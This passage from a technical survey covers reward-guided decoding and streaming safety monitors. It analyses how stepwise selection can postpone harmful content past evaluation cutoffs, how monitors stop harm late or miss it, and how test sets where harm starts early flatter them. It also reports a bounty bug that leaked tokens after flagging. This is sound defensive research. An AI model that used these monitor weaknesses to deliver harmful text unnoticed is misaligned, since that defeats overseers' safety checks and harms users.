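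Search also has a problem with wrong steps that score too well, and it gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a choice between one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, and every score includes independent noise of size σ. The best of the wrong candidates then gets an expected bonus of about

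σ · √(2 log(n − 1)),

because the search looks only at the luckiest of them. For 16 candidates, the formula gives 2.3σ. This is a large-n approximation, and the exact value is about 1.7σ. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives their estimate of the largest useful number of candidates, 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). It is about 8 when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

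One experiment tested beam search on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width 4, the search kept four prefixes and extended each in four ways. The two scorers were a process reward model and perplexity, which here rates a solution by the base model's average log-probability.

| Base model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
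|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Width 1 involves no selection, so accuracy there is about the same with either scorer. The process reward model was still helping at width 4, the widest search tested. Llama's drop in accuracy under perplexity scoring is uncertain because the standard error at width 4 is 3.4 points.

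Independent noise can't fully explain the losses. In the model of Dalal and colleagues, the correct candidate has the highest score before noise, and every candidate gets the same kind of noise, so the top-scoring candidate is still more likely to be correct than one picked at random. To do worse than a single attempt, the verifier must systematically favour some wrong solutions, which length bias could cause.

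Even rare errors of this kind are enough. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, one in 200 is wrong but outscores every correct one, and the rest are wrong and score below every correct one.

| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a wrong one | 50% | 8% | 4% | 27% | 72% |

Adding more candidates helps at first because at least one is likely to be correct, but beyond some number it hurts because the verifier is likely to badly overrate at least one.

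*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows how such failures accumulate over many steps. If a search that keeps only one prefix has a 2% chance of entering a dead end at each step, it has a 45% chance of doing so within 30 steps. The proof defines a dead end as a prefix that cannot lead to the right answer. Almost no prefix literally meets this definition, because a language model can always correct a mistake by starting again. In practice, the risk compounds to the extent that models fail to recover.

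Their remedy favors prefixes that differ from one another, because similar prefixes are likely to share the same scoring error. The method keeps the set of prefixes with the highest total score after subtracting B · √S, where S is the sum of similarities over all ordered pairs in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. For example, suppose the search can keep two of three prefixes, which score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.80. The first two are nearly identical (similarity about 1), and the third is unlike either (similarity about 0). With B = 0.3, the first two get 1.79 − 0.3 · √4 = 1.19, while the first and third get 1.70 − 0.3 · √2 = 1.28, so the search keeps the first and third.

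Joo and Klabjan found this method best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. They report an average relative improvement of 17 to 35% over ordinary guided beam search, but this depends heavily on two sets of only 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% counts as an 88% improvement. On the much larger GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.4.

Another remedy is to let the search undo its choices. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk that sometimes deletes the newest piece of text instead of adding more, so it can reverse an earlier mistake if a later score is low. They prove that for a broad class of verifier errors, this stops the damage from growing with response length.

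How well a verifier guides decoding also depends on what it learns to predict. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) defines the score as the probability of reaching the correct answer from the current prefix. In beam search, this verifier's lead over others widened as the number of samples rose from 4 to 100. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a verifier trained only on final outcomes was a competitive guide, while one trained on pseudo-labels, inferred automatically for each step, did much worse.

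### Safety without an answer key

Researchers could detect most of these failures only because they knew the right answers. Final judgments of harm usually come from another reward model or from people who may disagree. If the same model guides the search and scores the result, a harmful response that it overrates counts as a success.

A narrow gap between the top two candidates' scores is a warning sign that can be checked without an answer key. Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections by perplexity in biology and found that the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of them, so small scoring errors could decide the choice. But this check would miss a harmful response that the reward model badly overrates, because that response would win by a wide margin.

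Majority voting is also hard to apply to open-ended responses. When several solutions to a math problem reach the same number by different routes, their agreement is evidence that the number is right. Open-ended responses rarely agree in this way, and if they all share a harmful assumption, their agreement makes matters worse.

The effect of many candidates does carry over, and small error rates matter more in safety because a single harmful passage may cause damage. Suppose one candidate segment in 2,000 is harmful but outscores every harmless one. An unguided response of 20 segments has a 1% chance of containing such a segment. A decoder that chooses among 64 candidates at each of the 20 steps has a 47% chance, even if it removes every harmful segment that the reward model scores correctly.

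## How can choosing the best-scoring next step postpone or hide harmful content?

A decoder can pick the best-scoring text at every step and still produce a harmful response, even if its reward model judges every finished response correctly. Sometimes its choices push the harmful part towards the end. In other cases, the harm is spread too thinly to show at any single step, or an opening looks safe but has no good ending. The decoder also sometimes rejects a good response because it begins badly.

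### Two openings

Suppose a user asks a mostly harmless question that includes a request for hazardous details. The base model proposes two openings. Opening A declines the hazardous part and offers to help with the rest. Opening B starts with general background. The reward model scores A at 0.4, because A contains a refusal but no help yet, and B at 0.7.

| Opening | Score now | How the response ends | Average final reward |
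|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | always at 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.7 | harmfully at −1.0 in 70% of continuations, well at 0.9 in 30% | −0.43 |

Stepwise choice then goes as follows.

1. The decoder keeps B, which has the higher score, and discards A.
2. At the next step, one candidate adds more background (0.75), one declines the hazardous part (0.5) and one begins it (−0.6). The decoder takes the background.
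3. The same thing happens at the following steps. Further background keeps outscoring both the refusal and the hazardous part.
4. The background runs out, and only the hazardous part of the question is left. After several paragraphs leading up to it, the base model supplies the details 70% of the time and declines the other 30%.

At no step did the decoder prefer hazardous text to harmless text. Its only real mistake was the first one, when it discarded A.

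Trying several endings at the fork only partly solves the problem. If the decoder draws four endings and the reward model scores them correctly, at least one is good with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. The average reward is then 0.76 × 0.9 − 0.24 × 1.0, or about 0.44, well below the 0.8 that A would have given. The decoder needs nine endings to beat A on average, and even then 4% of the responses would be harmful.

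The next table assumes that the base model is equally likely to begin with A or B.

| Procedure | Average final reward | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.19 | 35% |
| Stepwise choice, one ending | −0.43 | 70% |
| Stepwise choice, best of four endings | 0.44 | 24% |
| Best of four whole responses | 0.82 | 1.5% |

Best-of-four does well because its options usually still include finished versions of A. The root of the problem is the 0.7 score, not choosing step by step. A step-by-step decoder would have chosen A if it had scored each opening by its exact mean reward, or by the soft value with any β below about 12.

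### Delay without intent

Selection alone can postpone harmful content, even if the language model has no tendency to delay it. Suppose every response reaches its hazardous part by the sixth segment, and candidate segments become more likely to begin that part as the background runs out. At each step, the decoder draws four independent candidates and takes a harmless one whenever there is one.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
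|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one candidate begins the hazardous part | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Responses that turn hazardous here, no guidance | 20% | 16% | 19% | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Responses that turn hazardous here, best of four | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% | 38% | 55% |

On average, the hazardous part begins at segment 3.2 without guidance and at segment 5.5 with it. The scorer detects every hazardous segment, but all the responses still end up harmful.

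A test that cut these responses off after four segments would find harm in 78% of the unguided ones and 7% of the guided ones. Guided decoding would seem to have removed nine-tenths of the harm, when it had only moved that harm past the cutoff. Length limits are therefore a concern in this research; Quamar and colleagues, for instance, scored responses of up to 128 tokens.

Delay can also be useful, because if a response may end harmlessly at any step, each extra step of background gives it another chance to do so. Delay does the most damage when the base model is already likely to go on to produce the hazardous part, as it is after opening B.

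### Early choices that later steps can't repair

Choosing one step at a time can lead to an arbitrarily large loss of reward. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* for any scorer that rates one action above another based only on the current step. Because the score doesn't depend on what comes later, one can construct a case in which the preferred action leads to zero reward and the other to an arbitrarily large reward.

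Keeping several prefixes doesn't remove the problem. If we add four decoys that all outscore the right first step, a beam of four drops that step before any later reward can show its value. These are worst cases built to defeat the scorer, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures occur.

In the same paper's experiments, an agent answers questions by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The researchers constructed traps, which are first steps that score high immediately but lead away from the answer.

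| Measure | Best single step | Beam search | Short lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average position of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

Beam search chose the traps more often than single-step choice did, but it also recovered more often and answered more questions correctly overall. The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced the trap, so the first choice largely determined the outcome in this test. An early mistake is easier to correct in a written response because the model can change course in the next sentence, but the experiment shows that a stepwise procedure may rarely do so.

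This kind of trap can also occur in greedy decoding without a reward model. In an example from *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the best response has a probability of 40%, while a different first token has a probability of 60% but leads to ten responses with a probability of 6% each. Greedy decoding chooses that token and can then no longer produce the most probable response.

### Harm spread over many steps

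A response can also become harmful even when no single step looks bad. Suppose each of 20 segments adds 0.04 to a measure of harm, a check rejects any segment that adds more than 0.1, and a total above 0.5 is unacceptable. Every segment passes, and the response ends at 0.8.

A reward model that reads the whole prefix might penalize the accumulated harm, but since the candidates share their earlier text, this may lower all their scores about equally. The candidates differ only in their newest segment, where a small gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small increase in harm. By the time the accumulated harm is unacceptable, the decoder may have no harmless candidate left.

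A running budget addresses this. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) starts with a fixed safety allowance, subtracts each token's harm score, and includes the remainder in the state used to choose later tokens. With an allowance of 0.5, the example above would have 0.02 left after 12 segments, and the thirteenth would exceed it. But a budget works only if the total harm is the sum of the individual scores. Five facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together would each score zero and leave the budget unchanged.

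Harm can also build up gradually over a conversation. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe interactions that are "locally acceptable yet globally destabilizing". One of their examples is a mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when a user is at risk of self-harm, which does so inconsistently when the warning signs build up over several turns. They write about dialogue systems in general, so their examples support the idea of gradual harm but not the claim that guided decoding causes it.

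### Safe dead ends

Some openings look safe but leave no good way to finish. The clearest account comes from robotics. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) study vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They define a safe dead end as an action that passes a check of the next few movements but leaves the policy with zero probability of completing the task safely. A different controller might still succeed from the same position.

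Two actions can be equally likely under the policy and have the same immediate reward and cost, even though one has some chance of leading to a safe completion and the other has none. A decoder that uses only these three quantities can't distinguish the two actions.

The proof constructs two actions with equal likelihoods, immediate rewards and immediate costs. The first leaves at least one safe route to the goal with positive probability, while after the second, every route the policy might follow fails or breaks the safety limit. Any score computed only from those three quantities is the same for both actions. The ideal score also includes the logarithm of what Nguyen and colleagues call the feasible-future mass, a weighted probability of safe completion. For the second action, this mass is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the ideal rule excludes that action.

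A second example in the paper has four actions. The first column of numbers gives each action's probability under the policy, multiplied by 27, and each later column applies one more test.

| Action | Policy alone | After a local safety check | After removing dead ends | After weighting by the chance of safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | **16** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8 | **8** | 0 | 0 |
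| Safe completion in 1 of 4 cases | 2 | 2 | **2** | 0.5 |
| Certain safe completion | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The selected action, in bold, is different for each test. A local safety check rules out the shortcut but leads to the dead end being selected instead. The best action is the one to which the policy gave the lowest probability.

For text, the feasible-future mass corresponds to exp(β · V), the factor that exact guidance needs. As in mathematics, literal dead ends are rare because the model can retract what it has written, but near-dead ends are plausible. For example, after an opening that promises a complete list, including the hazardous item, the model can still fail to provide that list, but the base model may seldom do so.

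The robot experiments also show that purely local caution can reduce task success. One decoder added the predicted safety margin of the next movements to the policy's log-probability. Across six simulated settings, it lowered safety costs by 36 to 88%, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points, and some of the reduction in safety costs came from attempts that ended early. Nguyen and colleagues' decoder also uses a rough estimate of what remains possible. It lowered safety costs by 2 to 58%, and task success was never more than 2.5 percentage points below that of the unmodified policy. These figures overstate the contribution of the estimate itself. When the researchers varied only that term, violations fell in five settings and rose in the sixth. Their decoder also reconsiders an action only after an alarm, such as a repeated failed movement, so it misses dead ends that raise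 no alarm.

### Good responses that begin badly

The opposite error is to reject a response that would have turned out well. Suppose a user asks whether a false health claim is true. One candidate begins by quoting the claim to refute it, and another begins with vague reassurance. The reward model scores them 0.1 and 0.6, because the first has so far only repeated something false. The finished responses would score 0.9 and 0.5, but the decoder discards the better one before the refutation starts.

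How often this has to happen depends on what the score measures. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, consider a filter based on V, the exact probability that the response will end safely if the base model continues it. The filter blocks any token that would take V below a threshold c. If a share p of the base model's responses to a prompt is safe, the proportion of those safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

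c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p.

The paper proves this, averaged over prompts, with a theorem about random processes, but for a single prompt it follows from counting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are safe and the threshold is 0.5. By the definition of V, fewer than half of the responses whose V falls below 0.5 at some point end safely, so the safe ones among them can't outnumber the unsafe ones. Only 100 responses are unsafe, so the filter disturbs at most 100 of the 900 safe ones, or 11%. At a threshold of 0.2, the limit is 25 responses, or 2.8%.

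An exact predictor therefore rarely rejects good responses, unless the base model is often unsafe or the threshold is high. If the base model usually goes on to refute the claims it quotes, V stays high after the quotation. This limit on rejecting good responses doesn't apply to a reward model that scores the quotation without accounting for what follows. It isn't guaranteed for learned estimates of V either, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses. They record the lowest score each response reaches, then set the threshold so that it rejects only a chosen share of them.

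They also compared their filter with ARGS, Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding and Li and colleagues' accept-or-reject method, using the same learned predictor for all four. Where the unguided response was already safe, the three older methods made the results less safe and less helpful, while the filter caused no significant decline. The loss of helpfulness is more informative than the loss of safety, some of which is unavoidable in this comparison because a replacement for a safe response can only be equally safe or worse.

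### Where the chess comparison stops

As in the horizon effect, guided decoding favors options that keep a bad event out of the evaluated part. But the two differ in ways that affect both the damage and the remedies.

Delaying a loss in chess usually makes it worse, because the opponent can enforce it. In Berliner's example, White loses the trapped bishop whatever he does, and each delaying move also loses a pawn. Nobody forces a language model to write the hazardous part of a response, so delaying the harm sometimes avoids it, and the background that delays it may even be useful to the reader. A user who keeps asking for the missing details is the closest equivalent to an opponent, but those requests come between responses.

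Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to each move before it sees the consequences, a decoder can hold back the entire response, score it when it is finished, and discard it if the ending is bad. In the example with two openings, this check would catch every harmful ending of B and could send the decoder back to A. This protection is lost if the user sees the text as the model writes it, or if an agent has already carried out its earlier steps.

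Finally, harm in a response counts once somebody has read it, whereas a chess player who recovers from a bad position loses nothing, because only the result of the game counts. If hazardous instructions appear in the third paragraph, a warning in the fifth doesn't take them back. A reward model that averages over the whole response, or gives extra weight to a responsible ending, can score such a response too highly even when it evaluates the full text. Searching until the position is quiet, as chess programs do, doesn't fix this mistake, because the final evaluation is itself wrong.

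### What the evidence shows so far

The mechanism follows from simple assumptions, but how large its effect is in real systems is unknown. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no study that measures postponement under reward-guided decoding, and none that uses the term "horizon effect" for it. The searches covered only arXiv, so they may have missed blog posts and company reports.

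The closest test is in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which compares best-of-20 with ARGS, controlled decoding and Rashid and colleagues' 2024 method on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Each method used a reward for helpfulness minus a weighted penalty for harm, and different models judged the results. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all the token-level methods produced less harmful but also less helpful responses than the unguided model. Best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and harm better than any other method that didn't change the model's weights. Without the penalty, though, it chose highly harmful responses, so scoring only finished responses doesn't protect against harm when the reward ignores it.

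Einbinder and colleagues also found that guidance reduced harm on average. On HH-RLHF, 84% of unguided responses were harmless, compared with 90.5% under controlled decoding and 93.5% with their filter. Both methods used a predictor trained to estimate whether the finished response would be safe. The 0.7 score for opening B does not include that estimate.

These results count against the claim that stepwise guidance generally makes responses more harmful. They don't show whether it postpones harmful content, because an average over whole responses doesn't distinguish a response that turns harmful in its last sentence from one that is harmful from the start.

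### An experiment on postponement

A direct test would compare guided decoding with best-of-N, using the same base model, reward model, prompts and amount of computation, and record where the first harmful sentence occurs. The prompts should resemble the example, with a harmless part and a hazardous part, so that a good partial answer exists. Responses should run to their natural end, because a length limit would hide harmful content that appears late.

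Best-of-N and guided decoding can generate the same number of tokens but use different amounts of computation. Sampling 16 whole responses of 400 tokens generates 6,400 tokens, as does building one response from 16 segments of 25 tokens with 16 candidates for each segment. But the reward model processes 6,400 response tokens in the first case and 54,400 in the second, because it rereads the growing prefix at every step unless it stores its earlier calculations. Best-of-N should get extra samples to equalize the computation.

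The judge should be a group of people or a model unrelated to the reward model, and shouldn't know which method produced a response. It should read the whole text before marking the first harmful sentence, so that it doesn't count a harmful quotation that the text later refutes. It must also separate harm from poor quality. In the BeaverTails comparison, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges.

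Comparing the average position of the first harmful sentence would be misleading, because guided decoding might remove early harm and leave late harm untouched. The average would then move later even though no response had its harm postponed. These invented results, per 100 prompts, show the difference between removing harm and postponing it.

| Result | Harm begins in the first half | Harm begins in the second half | No harm | Share of responses harmless at halfway that turn harmful later |
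|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 10 | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| Guided decoding removes early harm | 2 | 10 | 88 | 10% |
| Guided decoding postpones harm | 2 | 18 | 80 | 18% |

The last column helps distinguish between the two explanations. If guided decoding postpones harm, responses that are still harmless halfway through should turn harmful more often than they do under best-of-N. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 11% and 18% at the 5% significance level would require about 440 prompts per method. To check whether the choices cause the difference, the researchers could also complete the second-best candidate at a sample of steps and see whether it turns harmful less often than the chosen one.

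Testing whether selection delays forbidden content does not require dangerous text. Researchers could train a reward model to penalise finished responses that break a harmless rule, such as never naming a particular ingredient in a recipe. A word search would then find exactly where the first violation occurs. This test would not show how guided decoding handles harm that builds up gradually and has no clear first sentence.

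## Can a safety monitor judge a response before it is finished?

A streaming monitor is a safety classifier that judges a response while the language model is still writing it. On one widely used test, the best monitors stop more than nine in ten harmful responses by the end of the first harmful sentence. This is the most direct evidence on how well harm can be detected from a prefix, but in most of the test responses the harm begins in the first sentence. Monitoring is also easier than the task of reward models in guided decoding, because a monitor only decides whether to stop a response, not how it continues.

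If a classifier judges only finished responses, developers must either make the user wait for the verdict or show text that may turn out to be harmful. Judging early avoids this choice, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes two errors that can result. The monitor may stop a response that would have stayed safe, or it may stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part.

Even a short delay in stopping a response can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an offer of money to outsiders who could find a general way past Anthropic's monitors. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a bug had let users read up to 128 more tokens after the monitor flagged a response.

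### Monitors trained on finished responses

The simplest streaming monitor is an ordinary safety classifier that rereads the response each time it grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this by training classifiers on finished responses and running them on prefixes. They compared these classifiers with their own Streaming Content Monitor, which also learns from labels on individual words. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught.

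| Base model | Ordinary classifier, finished responses | Ordinary classifier, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The largest classifier still caught 98% of harmful responses when it judged prefixes, but it also stopped 37% of the harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor beat the classifier of the same size that read finished responses. However, that classifier was a weak baseline, because it did worse than the one with 1.5 billion parameters.

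*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in widely used classifiers. On its StreamSafe test set, WildGuard-7B reached an F1 of 95.4 on finished responses but flagged 45% of the safe responses before they were finished. LlamaGuard3-8B reached 91.8 and flagged 59%. A classifier can therefore judge finished text well and still be unusable on prefixes.

Part of the problem is that each token checked is another chance for a false alarm. With an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, a monitor would stop a third of all harmless 400-token responses. The real figure is lower because errors at neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, but developers still rarely let a single token trigger a stop. The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response only after flagging k tokens. As k increases, the share of its alarms that are correct rises from about 84% to 98%, while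 the share of harmful responses it catches falls from about 99% to 91%.

### Three labels for the same prefix

Training on prefixes avoids the mismatch, but it requires deciding how to label them. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the response in the training data goes on to explain how. The three main schemes label its prefixes as follows, where 0 means safe and 1 means harmful. The expected-harm figures are invented.

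| Prefix | Final verdict copied | First unsafe point | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| I understand. | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| I understand. To read your neighbour's email, | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| … first guess | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| … first guess the answer to their security question | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Sharma and colleagues copy the final verdict to every prefix. At each token, the monitor predicts whether the whole response will be harmful, and the application stops the response if the prediction exceeds a threshold. The training loss adds up the prediction errors at all tokens:

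loss = sum over t of BCE(y, p_t) + λ · (language-modelling loss),

where y is the verdict on the finished response, p_t is the prediction after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The second term keeps the model practised at predicting text. In a variant that worked better, p_t is the highest prediction so far, because an application that has stopped a response can't take the decision back.

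Labelling the word "I" as harmful is less absurd than it looks, because many harmless responses also start with "I", and those copies of "I" are labelled 0. If a share q of the training responses with a given prefix end up harmful, the loss is lowest when the monitor predicts q. A monitor trained on copied verdicts therefore learns a kind of expected harm, averaged over the endings in the training data. But developers generate many harmful examples on purpose, so q is probably much higher in training than in ordinary use.

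Anthropic changed this part of the method in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider a harmful and a harmless response with the same harmless opening. Copied verdicts push the prediction for that opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Their new loss weights each token by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all tokens s),

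where z_t is the monitor's raw score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and τ is 1 in their experiments. A positive score means "probably harmful". If a harmful response has scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three points, the last gets about 99% of the weight, so the low scores for the opening cost almost nothing. In a harmless response, a confident alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty, which makes sense for a monitor whose first alarm ends the response. The resulting score no longer estimates how likely the response is to end badly. It rises when the harm becomes visible, without anyone having to mark where that happens.

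Cunningham and colleagues applied this loss to a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the protected model's internal activations. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which evaluates both the user's request and the response. In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. The new loss doesn't explain the whole difference, because Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the older design.

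Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, looks for the point where the text first becomes unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers find it in a harmful response:

1. Several language models continue the response from each prefix.
2. A classifier judges each completed version. The prefix passes this test if at least 85% of the versions are unsafe or controversial.
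3. A large language model then reads the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next, and judges whether it is already unsafe.
4. The first token that meets both conditions is the boundary. It and all later tokens get the label of the full response, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

The developers added the third step because some language models produce harmful continuations regardless of the prefix, so rollouts alone can make harmless text look dangerous. In the example, 94% of the continuations of "first guess" are harmful, but the scheme still labels the phrase safe because those words reveal nothing yet.

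StreamGuard, from April 2026, instead trains on expected harm. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define the target for prompt x and prefix s as

V(x, s) = E[O(x, s + c)],

where c is a continuation drawn from a chosen set of language models and O is a safety classifier's score for the finished response, from 0 to 1. They estimate it with M rollouts:

V̂ = (1/M) · (sum of O(x, s + c_m) for m = 1 to M).

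The main version uses 16 rollouts per prefix, four from each of two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The target is the mean value of a prefix, with harm in place of reward and a mixture of the four models in place of the base model. At the last token, the target is the label of the finished response.

If half of all continuations are harmful, an estimate from sixteen rollouts is typically off by about 0.12. Much of this noise averages out because StreamGuard trains on many similar prefixes. But StreamGuard is likely to learn any systematic errors made by the classifier that scores the rollouts, which comes from the Qwen3Guard family.

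This labelling is expensive, so some developers try to avoid it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with labels for whole responses and refines them into token-level targets during training.

### How often monitors stop a response in time

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 unsafe responses released by the Qwen team. Human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence in each. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms on a different dataset, XSTest-Resp, whose harmless responses share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests.

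| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, 3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

Among the largest models, StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 responses on time without raising more false alarms. Among the mid-sized models, it stopped more responses on time but also raised more false alarms, so the comparison is less clear. The monitors also differ in their base models and training data, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

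According to a footnote in the paper, the marked sentence is the first one in the response in 91% of the examples, which limits what we can learn from these results. A monitor that stopped all of those responses on time and missed every later harm would score 91%, which falls between the two results for the largest models. Only about 73 of the responses turn harmful later, and Kavumba and colleagues don't report them separately. Even if they did, a measured success rate of 80% on 73 cases would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

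How the responses were selected probably also makes the test easier. The Qwen team removed responses with inconsistent annotations, and annotators are more likely to disagree about which sentence is the first unsafe one when harm builds up gradually.

### What caution costs

A developer can label each prefix by its worst or mildest rollout instead of averaging them all. Kavumba and colleagues trained otherwise identical monitors with each rule.

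| Label taken from | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rollout | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Mean of all rollouts | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Mildest rollout | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Using the mildest rollout is a poor choice here. Compared with using the mean, it lowers false alarms by 0.4 points but also lowers timely stops by about ten points. Choosing between the mean and the worst rollout is harder, because using the worst rollout stops 2.5% more of the harmful responses on time but also stops 2.3% more of the harmless ones by mistake.

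These percentages are similar, but harmful responses are much rarer than harmless ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful. In a million responses, training on the worst rollout would stop 25 more harmful ones on time and interrupt about 23,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 900 for each extra timely stop. XSTest-Resp is deliberately difficult, so this ratio should be lower in ordinary use, but the extra interruptions are still hard to justify unless the harm is severe.

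Labeling a prefix by its worst rollout overstates the risk, because one harmful continuation is enough to make the label "harmful". If 5% of continuations are harmful, at least one of 16 will be harmful 56% of the time, so a fairly safe prefix is often labeled harmful. Labeling by the mildest rollout understates the risk. If 95% of continuations are harmful, at least one of 16 will still be harmless 56% of the time, and the prefix will be labeled safe.

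The monitor's performance also depends on which models write the rollouts. With rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, it stopped 93.8% of responses on time and had 5.2% false alarms, compared with 85.9% and 4.4% with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone. This may be because Qwen refuses more often partway through a response, which makes dangerous prefixes look safer. A monitor trained on rollouts from one model may misjudge responses from another.

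### Where in a response does the harm begin?

The Streaming Content Monitor seems to offer better evidence about harm that appears late in a response. Its training dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,000 prompt-response pairs, and Li and colleagues report that harmful words are spread roughly evenly across the responses. The monitor has a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing 18% of the tokens on average.

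But harmful words can be spread evenly even if harm almost always starts early. When the prompt is harmful, harmful responses average 21 sentences, and 46% of those sentences are harmful. If the harmful sentences fell at random, at least one of the first two sentences would be harmful in 71% of these responses, and the first ten would all be harmless in only about two in 1,000.

The labels are also approximate. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful, including ordinary words. They had tried two more direct ways of finding harmful words and judged neither reliable.

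The 18% figure is the average point at which the monitor stops harmful responses. It doesn't mean that 18% of a response is enough to clear it, because the monitor has to read all of a harmless response to let it through. About half of the harmful responses triggered a stop within the first 10% of their tokens, and more than 80% did within the first 30%. For comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream was slower on responses that include the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. It detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

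According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful response in typical datasets is harmful from its first token, so a monitor can do well by judging the user's request without reading the answer. Na's (2026) results in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* are consistent with this. Na's ResponseGuard, which checks a response after every sentence, stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they finished, typically after 7% of the text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na explains that the early stops occur because harmful answers usually commit to their content in the first sentence or two.

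Some responses turn harmful only partway through. Li and colleagues give an example that opens by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, continues with "However", and then offers a step-by-step guide. They report that their monitor detects such turning points. Guided decoding might produce more responses like this if stepwise selection postpones harm. Success rates from collections where harm comes first may therefore overstate how well a monitor would work on guided text.

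A useful test would pair responses that share a long harmless opening, where one turns harmful and the other stays safe. A monitor that judged only the request or the opening would get half of them wrong. Evaluators should also separate the results by where the harm starts.

### Checking sentences and asking for a second opinion

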